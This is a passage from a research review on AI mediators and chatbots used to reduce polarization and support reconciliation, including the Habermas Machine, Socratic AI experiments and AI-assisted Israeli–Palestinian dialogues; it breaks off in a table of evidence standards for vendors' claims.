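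But new beliefs about the outgroup can also fade. A month later, participants in Kim and colleagues' study no longer saw the other party as closer to them. None of these studies checked whether the more accurate beliefs that Lira Luttges and colleagues observed lasted a week.

Differences in samples and controls make the durations harder to compare. Lira Luttges and colleagues' one-week study included only Democrats and left out the least partisan. Many participants rated Republicans near zero at the follow-up, which makes a small difference harder to detect. Walter recruited both liberals and conservatives and excluded people already in the middle, so everyone had room to move toward it. Kim and colleagues' comparison with an agreeing ally may have made the first-day effect look larger, and therefore the later decline steeper. Even allowing for these differences, the studies don't show that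 a single chat produces lasting warmth. The strongest evidence for lasting warmth comes from Gamba and colleagues' small group of student debaters, who talked with people rather than chatbots.

### Information, politeness or perspective-taking

There is little evidence that perspective-taking itself produces these effects. Outgroup chatbots mostly let people ask what the other side thinks, which is perspective-getting from a simulated source. When Zhu and colleagues had people argue the other side's case themselves, this worked less well at first than hearing it from a chatbot.

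Politeness matters more, at least for feelings. In Hruschka and Appel's study, a blunt bot and a friendly bot changed opinions equally, but only the friendly one made people warmer toward opponents. The control group also had a pleasant conversation, so pleasantness alone is not enough.

Information is the best-supported explanation, especially the discovery that opponents are less different than expected. But Lira Luttges and colleagues' main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They had another language model score 4,012 conversations from 1 to 5 on how far the bot contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented. Outgroup bots averaged 2.83 and the cats-and-dogs bots 1.33, but the scoring instructions required a 1 for any bot that represented no group, which created most of this gap. Their three-way comparison is better evidence, because the Republican bot made Democrats much warmer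 toward Republicans even though it was no friendlier than the bot that argued about pets.

In Walter's experiments, too, people who said they had learned something new moved further toward the middle, especially if they trusted the source. Enjoying the conversation made no difference once Walter accounted for learning and trust.

If the effect comes mostly from information, a chatbot may not be necessary. Walter's page of text moderated opinions as well as the AI did, and a page about what Republicans and Democrats believe could use real survey figures instead of a model's approximation. None of these experiments compared an outgroup chatbot with such a page. Until one does, designers have no good reason to assume that the conversation adds anything beyond making the experience more enjoyable.

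## AI mediators in group deliberation

An *AI mediator* summarizes the views of people in a discussion, rephrases their messages or proposes statements they might share. The opinions come from the participants themselves, whereas an outgroup chatbot replaces absent opponents with a model's approximation of, for example, a typical Republican or Democrat. The risk is that participants accept a shared text without ever having dealt with each other.

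The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

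### From private opinions to a group statement

The procedure copies the caucus in human mediation, in which the mediator meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. Groups usually have five members, who never talk to each other. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
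2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the 16.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
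6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner, and the two models use the critiques to produce revised statements.
7. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that a majority prefers to every rival wins, and near-copies of a statement can't split its vote. Everyone's ranking counts equally, but the rule does not protect a minority. Suppose three people rank statement A first, C second and B last, while the other two rank them in reverse. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, although two people rank it last and nobody ranks C last. Some other systems would help C because they favour statements that win approval on both sides of a divide. Under the Schulze method, any protection for the minority has to come from the drafting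 and the critiques.

### The British experiments

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

This lead over amateurs is modest. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, though participants still agreed with them more after adjustment for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, so the result gives little evidence about how a current model would compare with amateurs, let alone with professionals.

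The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into writing critiques, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used only some of them. Participants ranked the statements that used critiques above those that did not.

The researchers also asked people for their positions on each issue before and after the session. They measured *group agreement* as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

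Agreement did not rise in 75 comparison groups whose members rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues call this a direct, unmediated exchange of views, but participants only read what the others had written. The experiment therefore shows that the machine's statements raised agreement more than reading a few paragraphs by strangers did, but not that they raised it more than a conversation would.

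When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions seemed to converge in much the same way. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a good shared statement changes people's positions whoever writes it. If so, the machine's advantage is that it works in seconds instead of minutes and doesn't need a trained person.

Participants' reports also suggest that the statements often changed how people expressed their views more than the views themselves. In 60% of discussions, participants said their view had not changed, yet in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. These figures add up to 127%, so in at least 27% of discussions participants preferred the group statement but reported no change of view.

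### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the researchers found 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. These participants matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The group met online for an hour a week for three weeks and considered nine questions. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one did not hear from experts.

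Group agreement rose as before. On five questions there was some evidence that opinion moved in one direction across the groups.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

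The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

Every group in the assembly used the machine, so it is impossible to tell how far opinion would have moved if people had just spent an hour thinking about the questions. The researchers checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned toward one side, and found no significant relationship. But the estimate was in that direction and too imprecise to rule out a small influence.

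### Which minority, and which attitudes

To measure whose opinions the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques thus gave the minority slightly more than its share of the text. (The measure is rough, since it explained only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions.)

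More discussions ended with a larger majority (29% to 32%) than with a larger minority (20% to 26%). A person in the minority can see their objection in the final text and still switch to the majority's position.

"Minority" here means whoever disagreed with most of the group on one question, so the same person could be in the majority 15 minutes later. In an ethnic conflict, unlike in any of the British groups, the same people are usually outnumbered on every question that matters to them, and they know it before they start.

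The researchers also did not measure how participants felt about each other. Their article reports participants' positions on issues, how important they thought the issues were, how they rated the statements, and whether they said their views had changed. It reports no measure of warmth, trust or empathy toward opponents, no measure of how accurately participants understood them, and no later follow-up. The closest result to an intergroup attitude is the rise in support for admitting asylum seekers, but that is an opinion about a policy, and it comes from an assembly without a comparison group.

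### More respectful wording in a live argument

AI can also help opponents who talk to each other directly. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation for online text chats. In half of the pairs, the language model GPT-3 helped one person. It regularly offered that person three alternatives to a message before they sent it. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was a more polite version of the message. The writer could send one of these, with or without edits, or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

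Among pairs that received at least one suggestion, the partners of the assisted writers rated the conversation about 4 points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to hear opponents out and respect their right to a view. The assisted writers did not enjoy the conversation more, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. As the researchers intended, the AI had no effect on anyone's views about guns.

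Reciprocity is closer to the subject of intergroup conflict than anything in the British experiments, because the questions are about opponents in the gun debate generally. One question is whether it is important to imagine how things look from their perspective. But participants could agree that this is important without doing it, and nobody tested whether they understood their opponents any better. When Argyle and colleagues contacted people again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the effects had lasted.

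In full-length chats, which had four suggestions, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. This is weak evidence that more suggestions work better. Fewer than half of participants were in chats that long, and chat length was not randomly assigned, so the gain may reflect that people who stay in an argument respond better to politeness.

A partner who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" feels heard, but the writer may have clicked on that AI-suggested sentence without considering the partner's view. The experiment did not vary whether partners knew that AI had worded the message. If the benefit depends on partners not knowing, it may disappear as these tools become familiar.

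People now commonly use AI to help them write ordinary political arguments, where it isn't designed to bring people together. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, examined 6.9 million posts and comments from the largest political forum on Reddit. They compared the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. After the release, the language of liberals' comments became more typically Democratic and that of conservatives' comments more typically Republican, while both became slightly less toxic and hostile. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, or roughly 1% of the average comment's score of 0.17.

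The study was observational, and the two winters differed in other ways, including a national election three weeks before the release. Wang and colleagues' checks using other dates make the election an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out every other one. The researchers also had to guess from a comment's style whether AI had helped write it. As they stress, the study shows a change in what people posted, not in what they believed or felt. Still, politeness and partisan wording increased together, which is a reason for caution when judging a mediator by how polite the transcript is.

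### Questions instead of suggestions

In a third design, which researchers call *Socratic* AI, the AI asks users open questions about the reasons for their positions. It does not write for them, propose a text or give its own opinion. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 Americans on deliberation.io, a platform built for research on deliberation.

A matching registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), describes unusually good active controls. In the first experiment, on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns, some participants had the Socratic conversation. Others wrote a paragraph of reasons on their own, talked with an AI about their emotions, had an AI correct their grammar, or waited. The Socratic conversation moderated extreme positions more than the paragraph, the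 emotional conversation or the grammar help. So neither chatting with an AI nor writing down one's reasons can fully explain the result.

The second experiment compared the Socratic conversation with grammar help across three issues, abortion, handguns and voter identification. After the Socratic conversation, people with extreme views moderated them, endorsed fewer extreme comments and made more donations across party lines. The effect was largest on abortion, where the parties' supporters had initially agreed most, and hardly spread to issues that people had not discussed. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their position, easily swayed by political leaders or rarely in contact with the other party. Only some of the effect remained after a month.

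This pattern is a reason to expect less in harder conflicts, where many people are certain of their position and have often heard the other side's case. The donations are encouraging, but people may give to the other side's cause because they now find it more reasonable, without liking its supporters any better.

The registration listed more thoughtful arguments as a main goal, but analysis of the conversations suggested that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. This is some evidence that perspective-taking caused the change, though the experiments randomly assigned the conversation and not the thoughts people had during it.

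A newer experiment used similar questions to prepare people for a group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies in groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, they either watched an unrelated video, answered written questions alone or went through similar questions with a chatbot. The questions asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason.

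Discussions scored higher on a quality index covering reasons, respect and efforts to find consensus after the chatbot than after the video (d = 0.31) or the written questions (d = 0.27). The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. After the reflection, people who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy toward those who disagreed with them and a better understanding of those people's reasoning.

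These are self-reports from people whom a chatbot had just asked to consider the other side, so a demand effect is likely. The quality scores came from the same language model that ran the reflective chats, so they might favour the kind of reasoning the chats encouraged. Li and colleagues found the scores consistent with those from another model and with human judgments of 108 messages. They did not survey anyone after the day of the discussion. Still, this design has an advantage over the Habermas Machine for divided groups, because the participants have to answer each other.

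### Agreement and reconciliation

In the British experiments, *agreement* meant that people endorsed the same text or took the same side on an issue. *Reconciliation* means that members of groups that have been hostile come to trust each other more and expect to be treated decently. Either can happen without the other. Two neighbours can settle a dispute about a fence and still hate each other. In Mousa's football league, Christians kept training with Muslims even though they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before.

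People can agree on a text without understanding each other. They may accept it because it is vague, or for opposite reasons. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people endorse a statement because the process seemed fair rather than because they share the view it expresses.

Several critics argue that the procedure isn't deliberation. A critique in Communications of the ACM objects that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating, and that maximizing agreement neglects conflict and dissent. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be organized to reach consensus,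 so a machine named after him departs from his theory when it searches for the most acceptable text.

This is partly a dispute about the word "mediator", which the developers could settle by calling their system a drafting tool. The more practical objection is that people who never meet can't ask each other questions, explain what they meant or apologize. Groups that have killed each other's members probably need to do these things, even if a committee writing a parking policy doesn't.

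The developers largely accept this point. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that private mediation removes some social pressure but may fail to build the trust, empathy and reciprocity that often come from talking in person. They add that trust and empathy may matter more in resolving a conflict than in business or political negotiations over a document, and that even a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. However, their participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwelcome pressure to change their minds.

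Agreement can still be valuable in a conflict. Ceasefires and power-sharing deals are also written agreements, and people who distrust each other sign them. A shared statement might make later trust easier by showing each side that the other will accept something reasonable. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning members of two hostile groups to the Habermas Machine, a conversation or both, and measuring trust and cooperation some months later.

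Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe several other unsolved problems. An audit would have to check whether the model that predicts rankings is less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or belong to groups missing from its training data. Participants could exaggerate their opinions to move the statement closer to their own view. The system doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a well-written false statement. It has worked in groups of up to five, but with a thousand people it might produce something bland or include opinions that nobody expressed, without anyone being able to tell. The developers suggest merging statements in stages, first within small groups and then between them, so people can inspect each step.

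AI mediation may also deter some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a fair statement of the group's views will represent only the people who took part.

### Narrowing the range of views

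A mediator that looks for common ground may also reduce the range of opinion in a group. Group agreement rises when fewer people dissent, so the Habermas Machine's eight-point increase in agreement can count as progress toward a shared view if people were persuaded, or as a loss of diversity if they gave in. Participants' ratings of their positions don't show which happened.

*Consensus or Diversity?*, a small Dutch study by Xia, Wang and colleagues, had 16 students discuss climate policies in groups of four with two kinds of AI. In one session, the AI summarized the discussion and pointed out common ground. In the other, it introduced arguments from people whose views were missing, based on a national survey. With the consensus-seeking AI, more students moved further in the direction their group already leaned. This would be group polarization, which may also have made the Congolese talk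 show harmful. Neither AI did much to increase empathy or respect. The study had only four groups and no discussion without AI, so the polarization result is a reason to run a larger trial but isn't evidence that common-ground tools polarize people.

The summary can also leave out minority views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, are optimistic about AI in deliberation but warn that such views are often underrepresented both in models' training text and in the summaries models write. The Habermas Machine seems to have avoided this problem in small British groups, perhaps because the minority could object to the first draft. A system that writes only one summary would lack that correction.

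Even when a minority view reaches the group, people may ignore it because an AI delivered it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, the junior could send objections privately to an AI. To make it safe to disagree, the AI hid who had written the objections by rephrasing them and mixing them with its own counterarguments. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored.

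## Israelis and Palestinians: being heard, and AI-assisted common ground

Israelis have far more power than Palestinians. Israel has a state and an army, and Palestinians in the West Bank have to pass through its checkpoints. In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) tested whether the weaker and stronger sides of such a conflict need different things from a conversation. Their exercise included both sides, unlike the virtual-reality checkpoint film, which only Jewish Israelis watched.

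### Who writes and who summarizes

Six months after an Israeli invasion of Gaza, Bruneau and Saxe randomly assigned 65 Palestinians in Ramallah and 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv to one of three tasks. In the *perspective-giving* task, writers described one or two things that made life in their country most difficult, and a member of the other group sent back a summary. Listeners read such an account and summarized it in their own words without adding opinions. The researchers call this perspective-taking, but it is closer to perspective-getting. The control group read an essay by someone from the other side and wrote one of their own, with no partner.

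Writers and listeners could see their partner on video but communicated by typing in English for about 20 minutes. The partner was always a trained assistant from the other group, so no two ordinary participants talked to each other. When assistants played the writer, they followed a script that included a line meant to prevent defensiveness, such as "I know not all Israelis are like this". Bruneau and Saxe acknowledge that this was a best-case conversation.

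Before and after, participants answered nine questions about trust, empathy, warmth and similar attitudes, hidden among 50 others. The table gives the average change in points out of 100.

| Task | Palestinians | Israelis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an account and received a summary | +8.2 | +2.9 |
| Summarized the other person's account | +1.5 | +5.6 |
| Read an essay and wrote one, without a partner | −0.05 | +3.4 |

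The Palestinian result is clearer. Writers' attitudes improved significantly more than those of either other group. The control group had read an Israeli's account and written at least as much about their own lives, so neither information nor the chance to express themselves explains the difference. With only about 20 people per task, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the reported standard errors imply that the writers' advantage over the control group was between 2 and 15 points. Writers began with colder attitudes than listeners and so had more room to improve, but the control group began colder still and did not change.

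Among Israelis, only the listeners improved significantly, but the differences between the three tasks could be due to chance. Listeners gained 2.2 points more than those who read a Palestinian's essay and wrote their own. Perhaps Israelis benefited mainly from learning what a Palestinian had to say, and summarizing it added little.

A week later, no significant change remained in either group.

In Arizona, Bruneau and Saxe ran a similar experiment with 47 White Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants, most of them undocumented, six months after the state passed a harsh immigration law. White participants' attitudes improved by 6.8 points after listening and 2.9 after writing, a significant difference. Immigrants' attitudes barely changed after writing (+1.5) but worsened by 4.2 points after they summarized a White American's account of the problems facing White people. The experiment had no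 control group, so this decline is not strictly a backfire. It is still a good reason not to assume that giving both sides of an unequal conflict the same exercise is fair.

### Why the weaker side might need to be heard

Bruneau and Saxe suggest that members of weaker groups often feel voiceless, and that having someone from the stronger group listen to them meets their need to be heard. Saxe told MIT News that if people see being disregarded as the biggest obstacle to progress, being heard can partly remove that obstacle. People in the stronger group have different needs. They tend to think less about how others see things, so listening is more likely to teach them something new. They also want others to see them as moral, and listening politely gives them a chance to act that way.

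In support of this account, Palestinian writers warmed more to Israelis when they thought their partner had summarized their views well (a correlation of 0.45). How likeable or empathetic the partner seemed did not predict the change. The writers knew that the partner had been told to write the summary, so apparently the partner didn't have to agree with them or volunteer to listen for their attitudes to improve.

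But Bruneau and Saxe did not measure how powerful anyone felt. In each conflict, the two groups also differed in language and much else, so the two experiments can't establish that power was the reason. They also didn't test whether a summary from someone outside the conflict would work as well. This gap is important for designers of AI tools because a language model can summarize a person's complaint but doesn't belong to the group the complaint is about. If the benefit comes from being heard by an Israeli, even a perfect summary from a language model may not help.

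Organisers of ordinary dialogue programmes should consider who speaks first and for how long. Bruneau and Saxe cite an analysis of Israeli–Palestinian programmes in which Israelis did more of the talking. The programmes seemed ineffective, especially for Palestinians. This evidence is limited, but giving Palestinians more of the time needs no extra resources, so it is worth trying.

### Former fighters and their neighbours in Colombia

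In *The Effect of Perspective-Giving on Postconflict Reconciliation*, Ugarriza and Nussio (2017) tested perspective-giving in face-to-face groups. The participants were 429 Colombians, some former members of armed groups and others from communities affected by the war. According to Ugarriza's Panoramas article *An Experimental Approach to Deliberation in Post-Conflict Societies* (2016), mixed groups met in community centres and schools and spent 45 minutes discussing proposals for peace, without a moderator.

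Groups were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. Some were told to argue as ideal deliberators would, by giving reasons, appealing to the common good and reaching a joint decision. Others were told to share personal experiences so that listeners could understand their point of view, an instruction modelled on Bruneau and Saxe's exercise. The rest received the question with no special instructions.

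Overall, community members' attitudes to former fighters improved, and former fighters' attitudes to community members did not generally polarize. The improvement was most consistent, and proportionally largest, in the groups that shared personal experiences. This comparison between groups is more convincing than the overall improvement, because nobody answered the questionnaires without having a discussion.

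The experiment doesn't separate the effect of telling a story from the effect of hearing one, since people who told their own stories also heard everyone else's. It also doesn't cleanly test the idea that the weaker side gains more from being heard, because former fighters had once held power over civilians, but by the time of the experiment many were attending an official reintegration programme and depended on those civilians to accept them. Participants filled in the second questionnaire straight after the discussion, so the result could be as short-lived as the one in Ramallah.

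Still, people who had been on opposite sides of a war discussed it unsupervised, and on average their attitudes did not harden. Attitudes do seem to have hardened among the Congolese talk show's listeners, who mostly argued with people they already knew. Ugarriza also recommends focusing discussion on a shared future instead of the violent past, which is easier once most of the fighting is over.

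### Separate dialogues, then a joint one

After the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed, even Israelis and Palestinians who worked for peace doubted that a joint conversation could go well. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to hold one online with around 138 peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organizations. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose platform hosted the dialogues, and another of the researchers works for ALLMEP, so this is an account by the people who ran the project.

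The organizers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, because some might not fully identify with either of the other two. Each side first held its own dialogue. Israeli Jews went first, because the first group had to begin without any encouraging signals from the others, and the organizers thought it fairer to ask this of the more powerful side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza followed, then Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people joined the final dialogue among all three sides.

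All four dialogues followed the same procedure. Participants typed anonymous answers to questions and voted on a sample of other people's answers, and software predicted the votes they had not cast. A ranking method then picked out answers that seemed to have support on every side or, in the separate dialogues, across subgroups of one side. A GPT-4 model extracted the distinct ideas from these answers and drafted a statement for each, with instructions to keep participants' wording. Native speakers corrected the drafts, and representatives of the different sides approved them. Finally, all participants voted on all statements.

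The final tally included only votes people had actually cast, so the earlier AI steps could not have produced false agreement, though they could have discarded a statement that everyone would have supported. Konya and colleagues say the language model did in a few hours what can take negotiators months, but they did not have a human team draft statements for comparison.

Participants in the separate dialogues answered questions about, among other things, their *red lines*, meaning acts that they would refuse to commit or would not accept from the other side. Some of these matched. For example, Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as unacceptable, and Israeli Jews had said that they would not talk about deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared such results with the other sides to build trust before the joint dialogue.

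Israeli Jews had set a red line that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October. Some members of the small Israeli and Palestinian group reviewing the results feared that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. The group agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, which means calling it morally right, from explaining what caused it. Participants could then discuss causes without seeming to excuse killings. The group reached this solution by asking each other what they meant, without help from the software.

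### Ranking by the least convinced group

Counting all votes together would have let the largest side decide. The organizers expected unequal numbers and did not want to turn anyone away, so they scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, the score is

*a*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) = the smallest value of *a*(*s*, *G*) across all the groups.

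Suppose that 80 of every 100 participants belong to group A and 20 to group B.

| | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 40% | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84% | 40% |
| Second statement | 80% | 78% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 78 = 79.6% | 78% |

The first statement wins a simple count even though most of group B rejects it. The second wins under the lowest-group rule, and would still win if group A were ten times larger. The Habermas Machine's voting rule doesn't protect an outnumbered group in this way.

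The rule has a cost, which is that small groups make the score unreliable. If B had only 20 members, a true level of support of 78% could easily appear as anything from 60% to 95%. The problem grows when organizers also divide people by age, sex and religion, since a wrong prediction about one subgroup can sink a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore also selected statements with a method from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to posts. It fits this equation to the votes:

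vote ≈ μ + *i*<sub>p</sub> + *i*<sub>s</sub> + *f*<sub>p</sub> × *f*<sub>s</sub>

Here μ is how often people agree in general, *i*<sub>p</sub> is how readily this person agrees with statements, and *i*<sub>s</sub> is the statement's appeal to everyone. The last term reflects which side the person and the statement are on. If people on one side have an *f*<sub>p</sub> of about +1 and people on the other about −1, a statement with an *f*<sub>s</sub> of 0.5 gains half a point from the first side and loses half a point from the second. The organizers looked for statements with a high *i*<sub>s</sub> and an *f*<sub>s</sub> close to zero. This method finds the main division from the votes, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

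### What 84% agreement means

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. At least 84% of every side supported each one. The table shows half of them.

| Statement | Support in the least convinced group |
|---|---|
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
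| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

Participants also ranked the five demands. Each demand earned one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The organizers then averaged the scores across the three sides, with equal weight for each. The ceasefire and hostage release scored 0.88. Anyone who ranked it below first gave it at most half a point, so at least 76% must have ranked it first, on average across the sides. Participants therefore agreed strongly on which demand was most urgent, as well as on what was acceptable.

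The 84% figure does not measure overall agreement between the sides, because the organizers selected answers for their broad appeal and published only the statements of common ground that they intended for outside use. They withheld each side's separate figures to prevent anyone from using them to stir up division. Participants may have disagreed deeply on many other questions.

People also agree more easily on vague statements, as Konya and colleagues warn. Few peacebuilders would vote against recognizing trauma. The demand to end the occupation is much more specific and had the lowest support of the ten, which fits the warning. Even so, people could support that demand while having different borders in mind.

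The participants were all committed peacebuilders who chose to take part, so the results can't be generalized to Israelis and Palestinians as a whole. The study had no control group, and a few facilitated video calls or a committee with a shared document might have produced the same ten statements. Konya and colleagues believe the matching red lines restored some trust, but they report votes on statements, not measurements of trust before and after. They also did not measure any later effect on the conflict, and with so few participants they could hardly have detected one.

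The project does establish that people from all three sides completed the process during a war, in three languages, and approved the result. In *AI Pulse*, a summary written for ALLMEP, Levin-Schwartz (2024) reasonably calls this a sign of resilience.

### Later dialogues and the United Nations

The United Nations has used the same platform for peacebuilding since 2020 and has held more than 60 of these "digital dialogues", according to Konya and colleagues. They have taken place in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. The case most relevant to armed conflict is Libya, where the UN envoy Stephanie Williams used them during ceasefire negotiations. This repeated use shows that diplomats find the method practical, but it is not evidence that the dialogues have made any agreement more likely or longer-lasting.

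In June 2025 ALLMEP held a larger online dialogue and a follow-up poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, according to its project page *AI Pulse*. ALLMEP's *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris* reports that the results went to eight working groups at a summit in Paris, along with more than 80 reports and studies. The groups' leaders then presented policy proposals by video to representatives in New York, where France and Saudi Arabia were preparing a UN conference. Most experiments in this field give participants no such way to get their views to diplomats. But it is impossible to tell what the dialogue added, because so many other documents fed into the same proposals.

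Civil society leaders from both sides met in Paris again on 12 June 2026 and addressed a joint call to G7 leaders, reproduced in the French Foreign Ministry's *Appel de Paris pour la solution à deux États* (2026). Israelis and Palestinians signed joint peace plans long before language models existed, so a shared text is not in itself evidence that AI helped.

Involving ordinary citizens has been slower. ALLMEP has polled the Israeli and Palestinian publics since 2025, and the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes plans for the first online survey panel in Palestine. Konya and colleagues had named surveillance, poor internet access and the lack of such a panel as obstacles to representative dialogues. But a poll only records what people think, and doesn't give a Palestinian the experience of being heard by an Israeli. ALLMEP still describes dialogue between the two publics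 as an aspiration.

### Could getting along weaken the case for change?

Some psychologists object to this approach when one group has much more power than the other. Disadvantaged groups have often won rights by protesting, and people protest when they are angry about injustice. If friendly encounters make them less angry, the encounters may help preserve the inequality. On this view, the 8.2-point increase in Palestinian writers' warmth toward Israelis could be harmful as well as beneficial.

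Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. People who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), took part slightly less in collective action such as protests and petitions (−0.06, not clearly different from zero), and supported policies that would help their group slightly less (−0.07). A correlation of −0.07 accounts for only about 0.5% of the differences between people, and Reimer and Sengupta estimate that between a quarter and a third of studies would find the opposite pattern. But the correlation with perceived injustice was stronger (−0.13) in studies of adults' direct, positive contact, which is what peace programmes try to create.

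Defenders of contact can reply that these correlations don't show that contact causes anything. Of the 140 samples, 126 came from surveys taken at a single point in time, and only two came from experiments. Activists may avoid making friends in the advantaged group. People with more good encounters also tend to have fewer bad ones, and the bad ones may be what drives people to protest. When Reimer and Sengupta accounted for negative contact, positive contact no longer had a clear link to any of the three outcomes.

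That reply is strong for collective action, where the correlation fell to zero. It is weaker for perceived injustice, where the estimate only shrank to −0.05 and the range of plausible values, from −0.11 to 0.01, still includes the original figure. Reimer and Sengupta accept that programmes designed to create positive contact could make disadvantaged people less aware of injustice.

Much may depend on what people talk about. The Palestinians in Bruneau and Saxe's study wrote about checkpoints, the separation wall and relatives who had been killed, and still felt warmer towards Israelis afterwards. The peacebuilders also found common ground without dropping the demand to end the occupation, which appears in their joint statements. But neither project measured whether Palestinians were more or less willing to press for change afterwards, which is what the objection is about.

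A related problem is that ranking demands by their support in the least supportive group gives every side an equal veto, which is more useful to the side that is better off under present conditions. A demand backed by 98% of Palestinians and 50% of Israeli Jews would score 50% and probably disappear from the list, and the situation it was meant to change would continue. One remedy is to publish each side's most popular demands next to the shared ones, so that readers don't mistake the common ground for everything the weaker side wants. This would mean releasing some of the separate results that Konya and colleagues withheld for fear of misuse, a decision the participants could make by vote.

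## What a maker can claim, and the trial each claim needs

A school or city deciding whether to adopt one of these tools usually has to rely on what the maker says about it. The same web page can say that users liked the tool and that it reduces conflict, but a survey can establish the first claim in an afternoon, while the second needs a large trial lasting months or years. The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest, with the minimum evidence each needs. The figures in these example claims are invented.

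| Claim | Minimum evidence | Acceptable wording | Wording that overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users liked it | A survey of everyone who started, with the response rate | "70% of users answered our survey, and 90% of those found the chat worthwhile" | "Users became more open-minded" |
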